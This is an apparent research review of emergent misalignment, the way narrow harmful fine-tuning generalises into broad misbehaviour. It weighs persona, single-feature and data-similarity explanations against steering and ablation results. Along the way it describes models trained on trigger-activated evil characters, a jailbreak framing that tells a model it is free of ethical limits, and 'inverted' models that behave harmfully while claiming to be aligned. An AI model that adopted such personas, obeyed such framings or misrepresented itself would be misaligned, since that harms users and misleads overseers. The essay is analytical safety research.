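For example, suppose fine-tuning changes 100 representations, of which 40 are reused from pretraining and 60 are new. If researchers can interpret half of the reused ones but only 5% of the new ones, they will understand 20 reused representations and three new ones. About 87% of the changed representations they understand will come from pretraining, although only 40% of all the changed representations do. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

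These methods make such a bias likely. Vetter's team notes that its comparison can detect changes only in existing latents, and the same is true of OpenAI's. People then label latents by reading text, which works best when a latent responds to something people already have a word for, such as villains or sarcasm. Vetter's team calls its selection of latents subjective and says it may have missed relevant ones whose labels did not sound harmful. Most of the top 200 latents in its models had labels describing things unrelated to alignment, such as the structure of a prompt.

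Almost none of the random latents, which came from the same group, caused misalignment. This provides some reassurance that the latents with uninteresting labels were not responsible for it. But the researchers steered with one latent at a time, so they would have missed an effect that depended on many latents changing together, or on anything the autoencoder had no latent for.

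## One character, one feature, or similarity to the training data?

Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning changed several kinds of latent together, which steering with one latent at a time can obscure. Besides the harmful-sounding latents already described, it strengthened latents for role-play in all four of their models, and weakened latents for refusal, crisis response and the Assistant's own identity. A malicious character could produce these changes, as could a single feature for badness that influences all of the latents. They could also be separate changes that happen to come from the same training data.

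### When a cluster of changes is a persona

If a persona has to predict behaviour across situations, a cluster of changes should meet four conditions before we call it one:

- Traits that are neither good nor bad, such as charm or formality, change along with the harmful ones.
- Training data that suggest different characters leave different profiles of traits.
- The model's behaviour varies with the situation as that character's would.
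- The model describes itself as that character would.

A single badness feature would behave more simply. Let $\Delta_{id}$ be the change in trait $i$ after training on dataset $d$. If one feature does all the work, then

$$\Delta_{id} = a_d\, w_i$$

where $a_d$ is how much the dataset strengthens the feature and $w_i$ is how much the feature affects the trait. The choice of dataset can change the size of the effect but not its proportions. If one dataset raises illegal recommendations by 20 points and flattery by 10, another that raises illegal recommendations by 40 points must raise flattery by 20. (Real measurements would fit only roughly, since they contain noise and no rate can exceed 100%.)

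For example, a confidence trickster and a careless amateur might both give bad financial advice. The numbers in this table are invented to show how a model might change if it took on each character.

| Trait | Trickster | Amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial advice | +40 | +40 |
| Charm | +30 | 0 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 0 | −25 |
| Lies that benefit the speaker | +35 | 0 |

A single feature could not produce both columns. If it did, two datasets that increase bad advice by the same amount would also change every other behavior by the same amount.

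The two characters would also respond differently to circumstances. When there is nothing to gain, the trickster might give sound advice, perhaps to win the user's trust, while the amateur would do no better than usual. Access to a reliable textbook would improve the amateur's advice but not the trickster's.

A model's self-description is harder to use as evidence for a persona. The amateur would truthfully claim to mean well, the trickster would falsely claim the same, and an openly evil character might boast of being evil. Because a bad character can either admit or deny being bad, self-description is evidence for a persona only if researchers name the character beforehand.

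### Do different datasets leave different profiles?

Models fine-tuned on different data misbehave in different ways, which counts against explaining the misbehaviour by a single feature. Wang and colleagues scored their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on several kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. None of these patterns of misbehaviour matched the effect of steering with any one latent.

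Wang's team also found that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. This tendency is close to a neutral trait, and it fits a persona explanation because someone who tells you never to see a doctor may well be joking. But the obviously wrong training replies were often cartoonish, so the models may only have copied their tone.

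Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored the resulting 104 models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They excluded questions on the subject of the training data and measured each change as

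$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

where $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ before fine-tuning and $r_b'$ the rate afterwards. A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%.

They then compared these profiles with the usual misalignment rate, which comes from the eight open questions Betley's team used. The rate correlated strongly with the average size of the changes (rank correlation 0.84), but it left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. Two models with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, whereas resampling the questions for a single model produced a difference of only 0.07.

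This is weaker evidence against a single feature than it looks. About a quarter of all possible pairs had exactly the same rate, so in many of them both models probably scored zero, and a score of zero can hide changes. For example, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 averaged over the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. The pairs also mix models, and a badness feature might affect discrimination more in one model than in another, so comparing datasets within one model would be a better test of fixed proportions. All eight behaviours are faults, so the benchmark doesn't test whether neutral traits also change.

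Different profiles don't establish that there are characters, either, because fine-tuning might strengthen one feature for sarcasm and another for cruelty, in proportions that depend on the data. A persona account also implies that traits should combine as they do in people.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It describes fine-tuning models on items from questionnaires that measure traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. As few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks, in a pattern resembling that of antisocial people in a companion study. However, a personality questionnaire describes the character almost outright, so it requires much less inference than insecure code does.

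Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, mapped how models represent personality traits and found that the arrangement was highly stable between aligned models and their harmful fine-tunes. This suggests that fine-tuning shifts a model's position within an existing arrangement of traits, and the finding is in some tension with the persona-model collapse proposed by Costa and Vicente. But a single feature could also produce that shift.

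### Training characters on purpose

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance as three deliberately different characters: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, and a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 replies for each character in each subject. The team fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these replies, and other copies on the incorrect advice from Wang's team.

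The trained traits also appeared in subjects outside the training data. In another experiment, the training replies showed the character only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil". After training on 500 examples with the trigger and 500 ordinary ones, the trigger sharply raised the trained trait but left the other two traits low, whereas a single badness feature should have raised all three.

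Su's team also found that training on incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on a broad knowledge test, while training on evil replies hardly affected them. We would expect this difference if the first kind of training taught models to act like a careless amateur and the second like a competent villain. The content of the replies could also explain it, because the evil replies contained good information. In one example, a user's ankle hurts after cold showers. The evil assistant names poor circulation as a possible cause, much as the correct reply does, and then recommends letting the problem fester. A model trained on such replies is unlikely to lose its knowledge, whether or not it has learned a character.

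Su and colleagues tabulate results only for jailbreaks, measured by how often the models gave usable harmful content. They combined 100 harmful requests with a framing suited to each character, such as telling the evil model that it is intellectually superior and free of ethical limits.

| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, trained on the character | 76% | 56% | 72% |
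| Qwen, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on the character | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The hallucinating models did almost as much harm as the evil ones, which is odd, because someone who makes things up has no particular wish to help with crimes, and invented instructions shouldn't be much use to a criminal. A general weakening of refusals would explain this better. Su's team compared these models only with the originals, so we don't know how easy a model trained on harmless replies would have been to jailbreak. But the models trained with a trigger still refused 92–97% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so in those models the weakening was not general.

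Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes mainly from character, because the evil replies caused strong misalignment and the incorrect advice caused almost none. But they asked GPT-5 for "overt malice" in the evil replies, so the fine-tuned models didn't need to infer a character from ambiguous behaviour. The weak effect of incorrect advice also leaves little emergent misalignment from such advice to explain in these two models. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model distinct characters, but not that bad advice or insecure code does so.

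### Does the model describe itself as it behaves?

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, used narrower training data and compared how the models behaved with how they described themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets and asked each model 350 questions about dangerous activities, stereotypes and other sensitive subjects. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and answers that scored above 3 counted as harmful.

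The researchers then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. They used 150 such pairs. In a further test, they showed each model its own earlier answer beside an invented answer of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to give.

The models fell into two groups. In one, models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. They recognised their own harmful answers 88–99% of the time, but did no better than chance with their harmless ones. Weckauff and colleagues call the models in this group coherent personas.

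Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. The insecure-code model picked out its harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call these inverted personas. But when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, that answer was harmful for 97% of questions with the security model, 92% with the legal model and 65% with the insecure-code model. The range for the coherent group was 87–93%.

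(Taking the worst of ten makes these rates look high. If a model had a 20% chance of answering harmfully each time, its worst answer out of ten would be harmful about 89% of the time.)

The same division appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. The coherent group chose the misaligned description 76–95% of the time, and the inverted group chose the aligned one 86–99% of the time.

A model's conduct and self-description can evidently change separately. The security model behaved at least as badly as the medical one but described itself as aligned, which could not happen if a single feature moved both in fixed proportion. In another experiment, training a model to claim consciousness before training it on bad advice increased its self-reported misalignment but barely changed how often it answered harmfully.

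The coherent group behaves as the persona-selection account would lead us to expect of an openly malicious character. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that in the inverted group, training strengthened the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. That may be true, but then one character no longer explains both the behaviour and the self-description. A single character could still explain both if these models play a trickster, who would naturally deny being harmful. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the persona will be, so it would have fitted either group.

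The trickster explanation does at least have another testable implication. A trickster should lie when lying serves a purpose, so the inverted models should deceive users more than the coherent ones do in situations unrelated to self-description. If both groups were equally honest, the inverted models' denials would be better evidence of two separate dispositions than of one deceptive character.

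All three datasets in the coherent group come from one earlier project, and the three in the inverted group come from two others. A simpler possibility is therefore that the difference depends on how each project wrote its replies, for example on how obvious the harm was, rather than on whether they concerned medicine or law. Rewriting the medical and legal datasets in each other's style would help separate these explanations.

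The researchers also looked for directions in the activations that corresponded to harmful behaviour and to self-description, and found that the two were almost at right angles in every model. This fits the idea that harmful behaviour and self-description are separate, but it doesn't explain why the groups differ, because the coherent models showed the same thing. The directions also came from different tasks, one with free answers and the other with ratings and choices, and that difference alone might explain the near-right angle.

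### Distance from the training data

A different approach is to ask which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this depends on how similar a question is to the training data, and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They tested the idea as follows:

1. They sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models, and kept the 822 that a small model told to be evil had answered harmfully.
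2. They ran these prompts and the training prompts through the chat model before the harmful fine-tuning, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. They averaged the activations for the training prompts to get a central point $\mu$, and measured the distance of each test prompt's activations $h$ from it as $1 - \cos(h, \mu)$.
4. They fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score the harmfulness of its answers to the test prompts from 0 to 100.
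5. They sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20, and compared distance with the average harmfulness of each group.

The analysis covered 12 pairings of six models with four datasets (insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports). The average rank correlation was −0.73, so the groups furthest from the training data usually got the least harmful answers. In the same models before harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning, not from some questions being more dangerous to begin with.

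Unlike the persona rule, this method gives a number for each question before training. It is less precise than −0.73 suggests, though, because averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship were a straight line with unrelated noise, a correlation of $r$ between individual prompts would become

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1 - r^2)/20}}$$

after averaging in groups of 20. A value of −0.73 would then need an individual correlation of only about −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between prompts. The real figure may be higher, but the grouped results can't tell us how well distance predicts the answer to any one question.

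The main results also use the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting. Li and colleagues show that the pattern holds across many layers, so it isn't just a result of that choice, but the average correlation would probably be weaker if they had fixed the layer in advance.

The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. In Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, it changed sign under ordinary straight-line distance, which in that model mostly reflected the overall size of the activations.

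A more serious complication is that, for the three advice datasets, questions that left the model more freedom also tended to be closer to the training data. A request for life advice gives a model more opportunity to be harmful than a request to translate a sentence, so in eight of the 12 settings, the apparent effect of distance may partly reflect this difference in opportunity. Li's team found no link between freedom and distance for insecure code, and those four settings still showed the pattern.

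Finally, the scores are noisy. On 200 answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.60 with human scores. Random mistakes would tend to hide a relationship rather than create one, so the noise doesn't undermine the result unless the judge made different mistakes on nearby and distant questions.

#### Changing the format

If similarity matters, changing the format of the training data should change the effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. Data in the code format caused less misalignment on the usual test questions, which are conversational, with an average drop of 52.5%.

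The new format changes what the examples suggest about their author, although Li and colleagues describe the content as unchanged. In the advice version of one insecure-code example, the Assistant adds that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness". In the code version of the aesthetic preferences, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos is a value returned by a function and could be a placeholder. A defender of persona explanations could argue that the advice versions reveal more about the speaker. But that explanation comes after the results, while Li's team had a reason to expect an effect before running the experiment.

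The format also affected the direction in which fine-tuning moved the activations. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
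| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

These results count against the earlier proposal that all misaligned models share a single direction. The low similarity between medical advice and insecure code could reflect different characters, such as a quack and a saboteur, but that doesn't explain the Qwen results. Giving dangerous medical advice and liking bad music suggest very different people, yet their directions were more alike than those for two versions of the same medical advice. The style of the conversation seems to matter more here than the character of the speaker.

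Li's team also removed directions from Olmo after training it on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased them to 15.28%. If the two models shared a badness feature, we would expect both removals to reduce misaligned answers. However, the increase is hard to interpret because the two directions were almost unrelated and the researchers don't report the effect of removing a random direction. The ablation may have disturbed something else that had kept the model well behaved.

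#### Is an "act evil" prompt a fair comparison?

Li and colleagues base their case against personas mainly on a comparison with models that had no harmful fine-tuning. They told some of these models to be evil and gave others eight examples of evil answers. They reason that if emergent misalignment were an evil persona, these models should show the same relationship between distance and harmfulness as the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models in this comparison were all trained on insecure code, and the test used all 2,000 prompts.

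| Method | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo 3.1 | Gemma 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

The average correlation for the evil instruction is close to zero (−0.08), but the results vary widely between models. In Olmo, the instruction produced about the same correlation as fine-tuning did, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two methods there. The methods clearly differ in the other three models, including Gemma, where the instruction produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

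Where they do differ, the instruction may be a poor substitute for a trained persona. It applies equally to every question and asks for open villainy, whereas insecure code suggests someone who does harm quietly, and perhaps only sometimes. On the persona-selection account, the prompt can also affect which character a user meets, so a malicious character learned from coding examples might well appear more often in similar contexts. The comparison is therefore evidence against a complete switch to a villain who behaves the same way everywhere, but Marks and colleagues don't claim that such a switch occurs.

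A fairer comparison would apply the distance measure to a model that had learned its character through fine-tuning. Models trained on the evil replies from Su's team would be suitable, because the character behind those replies is clearly evil. If those models also became less harmful as questions moved away from the training data, the pattern would be a general property of fine-tuning and no evidence against personas. If they were equally harmful at every distance while models trained on insecure code were not, Li's team would have a much stronger case.

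#### What distance leaves unexplained

Distance was also a poor predictor when Li and colleagues changed the wording of questions without changing their meaning. They added random tokens to the end of the eight questions from Betley's team, making 200 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. Average harmfulness differed by 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model, but distance hardly predicted which versions would be worse, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in the three models tested.

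This is also a problem for persona explanations, since a random token at the end of a question shouldn't change anyone's character. Some of the spread is probably chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 35 points, the averages of 30 answers would span about 35 points across 200 versions even if the added tokens had no effect.

But chance can't be the whole explanation, because Li's team found a direction that partly predicted the differences. They fitted it to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores on the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, by choosing the $v$ that minimises

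$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl((x_i - \mu)\cdot v - y_i\bigr)^2 + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the original model's average activation over its answer to prompt $i$, $\mu$ is now the corresponding average for the training data, $y_i$ is the score after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large values of $v$. The correlations were 0.53 to 0.75 with the effects of the added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 with the effects of paraphrasing. This prediction is useful for new wordings, but it can't be made before training because it requires scores from the fine-tuned model.

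Similarity to the training data helps predict where misalignment will appear, but is of little use for predicting what form it will take. A question close to the insecure-code examples could equally have received a careless, technical or sarcastic answer. Li and colleagues measured only harmfulness, so they assumed the change that the persona-selection account tries to explain. The two approaches could be combined, with distance from the training data predicting how strongly a question brings out the new behaviour and the character predicting what that behaviour is. To test the character's predictions, researchers would have to measure traits such as charm, competence and honesty at each distance, as well as harmfulness.

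## Do persona directions cause the shift?

Measuring more traits could show which character a fine-tuned model resembles, but not how training produced the resemblance. To study that, researchers add or remove persona directions inside the model and check whether misalignment appears or disappears. How much this shows depends on when they intervene and what else the intervention changes.

### What steering and ablation can establish

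If steering a model that hasn't been fine-tuned along some direction makes it malicious, that direction is sufficient for malice, at least at that strength. But fine-tuning may produce malice in another way. Steering also doesn't show which training data would have the same effect. Vetter and colleagues caused misalignment by steering with some latents, but fine-tuning on human-written documents that strongly activated those latents did not reliably cause it.

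Ablating a direction in a fine-tuned model tests whether the model's misbehavior depends on that direction. But it may depend on the direction for reasons unrelated to what training changed. For example, a model that could not represent harm at all would presumably give no harmful advice, however it was trained.

The persona-selection account makes a claim about mediation, which is that fine-tuning moves the model towards a character and that this movement causes the broad misalignment. To test it, a researcher would repeat the fine-tuning while holding the model's position along the direction where it was in the original model. The share of the effect that depends on the movement is then

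$$\frac{r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{held}}}{r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $r$ is a rate of misaligned answers. If ordinary fine-tuning raises the rate from 0% to 20%, and fine-tuning with the position held raises it only to 5%, the share is 75%. The model must still learn the narrow task, or the intervention may simply have prevented learning.

Ablation only approximates this test, because it sets the position along the direction to zero instead of restoring its original value. It therefore also removes whatever the original model used the direction for. Researchers need to ablate random directions as a control, since removing any part of a model's activations may do some damage.

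### Directions taken from misaligned models

Soligo's group made an early causal claim in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Mohammed Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the group fine-tuned copies of one model on different narrow datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each copy. The directions were similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

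These models evidently relied on something they shared. But the researchers extracted the directions from models that were already misaligned, so a direction could be a result of training rather than something training used. As Nadaf notes, the researchers only hypothesized that such directions already mattered in the original model.

Other results suggest that different datasets have less in common. Li's team found that removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model made a medical-advice model worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that removing a code direction did not fix a model trained on bad medical advice. They also show that ordinary cosine similarity can make unrelated changes look alike, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Correcting for this reduced the similarity between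 their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected similarity between any two of their four datasets was 0.27, for code and medicine. Repeated runs on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

### Directions fixed before fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted directions from an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. The model answered 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral prompt.
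2. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as giving "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt that described careful, helpful guidance.
3. Nadaf subtracted one set of activations from the other and kept the four directions that captured most of the difference in each field.

The words of the answer were identical both times, so the difference could come only from the prompt. The sets of directions for two different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008. About 82% of that overlap lay outside the directions that Nadaf found for writing style.

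This suggests that the model represents something about the speaker that carries over from one field to another. It may not be a character, though, because the two prompts also differ in how harmful the advice is, and a general feature for harmfulness would pass the same test. Comparing two equally harmful speakers, such as a con artist and a careless amateur, would come closer to isolating character.

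Nadaf saved the directions before running the fine-tunes, so the results could not influence the choice of directions. In the main experiment, Nadaf removed them at three layers throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then restored them for the evaluation. In other experiments, Nadaf removed them from a model that was already misaligned, or added one of them to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers, persona directions | Misaligned answers, random directions |
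|---|---|---|
| None, after ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added to the original model, at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | 0% at every strength |

The zero in the second row is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. Misalignment also stayed at zero when Nadaf used extreme sports advice, which otherwise produced a rate of 25.9%.

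#### What the removal prevented

Fine-tuning without the persona directions eliminated the broad misalignment, but it also eliminated the bad financial advice the model was being trained to give. The model gave bad advice on 90.2% of financial questions after ordinary fine-tuning and on none after fine-tuning without the persona directions. Nadaf had decided beforehand to accept a drop of at most five percentage points. If the model never learned to give bad financial advice, there was nothing to generalise, and the experiment cannot show how generalisation works.

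Nadaf adds that both figures come from one judge's alignment score, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would lower both. The intervention may even have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character. Asking the model to play a bad adviser would have tested this, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

The model may still have learned to give bad advice, but only when the directions are missing. Restoring them for the evaluation made the conditions different from those in training, much as removing an inoculation prompt does. The random directions are a weak control for this because they carry much less of the model's normal activity. Testing the model with the persona directions still removed would help show whether it learned to give bad advice.

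When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, 36% of the misalignment disappeared (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The rest may have remained because the trained model had other ways to produce it. Steering caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did, but at the highest of the five strengths it shifted the activations by 30% of their typical size. Steering is better evidence about fine-tuning if fine-tuning moves the model a comparable distance along the same direction.

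### The first training step

If a model infers a speaker from its training data, the inference might begin to affect it immediately. To look for this, Nadaf paired a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of a set of unrelated questions and calculated

$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer})$$

which rises as the misaligned answer becomes relatively more likely. Nadaf then calculated how much the very first update of fine-tuning would raise $M$ for each question. The first update on insecure code raised it more than the first update on the educational version of the same code in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was small, at about 7% of the increase that the two versions had in common.

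Across the groups of questions, the calculated increases also correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes in $M$ over the next 375 steps. However, most of this predictive success comes from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the data contain. The calculation for one dataset predicted the effect of the other nearly as well. A first update on harmless conversations pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code did.

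The models' actual answers also did not show the expected contrast. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. Since calculating $M$ does not use the persona directions, even a forecast specific to insecure code would not show that those directions caused the change.

### Spreading the bad data

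The persona-selection account gives some reason to expect more misalignment when the same amount of bad data covers more fields. Someone who gives bad advice in one field might not know the subject, but bad advice in four fields suggests something more general about the speaker.

Nadaf tested this with a fixed total of 230,447 tokens, comparing a model trained on a mixture of all four fields with the sum of four adapters, each trained on one field's share of the data. The combined adapters raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 116, and the mixture raised it by 12.6 more. A mixture of harmless data from four fields raised it by about 115, so the bad content accounted for only about a tenth of the first mixture's increase.

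This supports the prediction on the measure Nadaf chose beforehand. But the mixture also raised the log-probability of aligned answers more than the combined adapters did, and on the full difference $M$ the advantage reversed. In the models' answers, misalignment was 26.9% for the mixture and averaged 15.4% for single fields, a gap that could easily be chance ($p = 0.15$). A mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%.

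Even a clear result would not have supported the persona explanation over the view that general misalignment is easier to learn. When the training data spans four fields, a narrow solution has to cover all four, while a general solution stays the same.

All of these results come from one researcher, one 14-billion-parameter model and one way of fine-tuning it. Nadaf recomputed 24 headline quantities from the raw files and they all matched, but says that 2,081 of the 3,829 entries in the project's records have not been rechecked. The directions also come from a model that had already been post-trained, so the results do not confirm the persona-selection account's claim that pretraining created them. Drake and Eberstadt detected their persona direction in a base model, but note that modern pretraining text may already include writing by aligned chat models.

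### Same data, different training method

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both by updating all of its parameters and by training LoRA adapters of different ranks, where the rank limits how many independent changes an adapter can make to each weight matrix. They then compared the average change in activations with a persona direction, which they computed by subtracting activations on aligned answers from activations on misaligned ones.

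| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine similarity of the change to the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All parameters | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The data suggest the same speaker in every row, so evidence about the speaker alone cannot determine how far misalignment spreads. This favours the view that ease of learning matters. Drake and Eberstadt combine that view with the persona explanation. They propose that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it reuses a malicious persona that already makes such code more likely. They propose that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the separate skill.

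Their explanation has to allow for several exceptions. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, low-rank adapters caused little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment in the 32B model, at a rate of about 22%. OpenAI's researchers also produced broad misalignment by fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some training tasks lie closer to broad misalignment than others, and that the distance depends on the model. But their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code, and they cannot measure it in GPT-4o. Until someone can measure this distance before training, the explanation can fit almost any pattern of exceptions.

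The similarities in the table are also small. A cosine of 0.17 means only about 3% of the squared length of the change lies along the persona direction. That 3% might still matter more than the rest, so interventions are needed to find out.

#### Moving and removing the persona

Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers averaged 2.83% across three runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because it had produced only one misaligned answer from which to estimate a direction. Adding the persona direction was therefore enough to cause a small increase in misalignment. In the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own persona direction after training reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random one left it near 22%.

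Drake and Eberstadt ran the experiment that comes closest to testing mediation. They removed the persona direction while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code, then restored it for the evaluation. Broad misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction and 4.75% with no removal. Most of the narrow behaviour remained, with insecure code at 8.0% compared with 10.4% in the random control. If the original model's misalignment rate was close to zero, about two-thirds of the broad effect depended on the persona direction.

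That is better evidence than Nadaf's larger reduction, because the model still learned much of what it was trained on. But each condition had one training run and 800 answers, so the comparison is between roughly 13 misaligned answers and 35.

#### Pushing training away from the persona

Steering a model away from the persona during training can increase misalignment, even when the aim is to prevent it. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7B model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, and the increase appeared in all three training runs. When they steered along random directions instead, misalignment was 15.5–19.4%.

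They attribute this to compensation. Suppose fitting the data requires moving the model five units towards the persona, and steering pushes it four units away. Training must then move the model nine units, and all nine remain when the steering stops. Ablation does not encourage the same overshoot, because it erases any movement along the direction during training.

In a separate experiment, steering a model towards the persona while training it on insecure code caused no more misalignment than random steering. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that steering along the persona direction is not enough to make training produce the behaviour. But we would expect the same result if training compensated for the steering, since the steering supplies some of the movement that the model would otherwise have to learn.

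The rise to 49.7% is good evidence that training on bad medical advice uses this direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents a character. Bad medical advice is harmful, so training would also have to compensate for a push away from harmful advice in general.

### How the other characters move

Studying a single direction can't show whether fine-tuning has changed who the Assistant is or has made every character worse. To address this, one forum study compared the model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning as it played between 48 and 200 roles.

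Most of the movement was a single shift that all the roles shared. A control model that stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning also showed a shared shift, so the shift alone is not a sign of misalignment. But in the misaligned models, the Assistant often moved further than the other roles. Within each model family, the models that gave the most misaligned answers also tended to be those whose Assistant had moved furthest from the other roles. The persona-selection account would lead us to expect this. But each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful significance test.

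The roles also spread over more directions after fine-tuning, in both the control and the misaligned models. In Qwen3, by contrast, the spread narrowed slightly, which Costa and Vicente took as a sign of collapse.

The researchers then steered the misaligned models against each kind of movement. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but failed in Llama. Steering against the Assistant's extra movement worked less well, though it should have worked better if the Assistant's change of character were the main cause.

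## Fine-tuning effects that no persona direction accounts for

Most steering and ablation experiments start from behaviour that already looks like a character trait, such as malice. Fine-tuning also has effects that suggest no particular character, or that appear in text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Some of these effects contradict a version of the persona-selection account. Others fall outside its scope, which limits how much it explains but doesn't count against it. To tell them apart, we have to ask what a supporter of the account would have expected before seeing the result.

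### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. As in Tan's experiment, a model told to love owls passed the preference to another copy of itself through lists of numbers, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that this works mainly when the teacher, which writes the data, and the student, which learns from it, start from the same parameters.

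Applying the persona rule means asking what sort of character would have written the training data. Nobody could tell from a list of numbers which animal its author liked, so the rule yields no prediction here.

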